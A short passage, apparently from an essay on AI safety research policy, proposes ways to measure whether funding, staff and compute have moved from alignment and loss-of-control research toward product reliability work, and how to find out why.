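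It would be easier to tell whether attention has moved if funders published their grants by the kind of risk they address, with a separate category for work such as sandboxing that serves several purposes. AI companies could also disclose how many people and how much computing power they assign to alignment, control, product reliability and security, and how those numbers have changed. The two government institutes could do the same for the years before and after their names changed.

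Those figures would show any shift in attention but not its cause. To find the cause, researchers could ask grantmakers which proposals they rejected or postponed when they funded reliability work, and ask reliability researchers what they would have worked on otherwise. If most of these researchers had left alignment or turned down jobs in it, the fear of diversion would be well founded. If most had come from ordinary software engineering, the growth of reliability work would have added people to AI safety without taking much away from research on loss of control.
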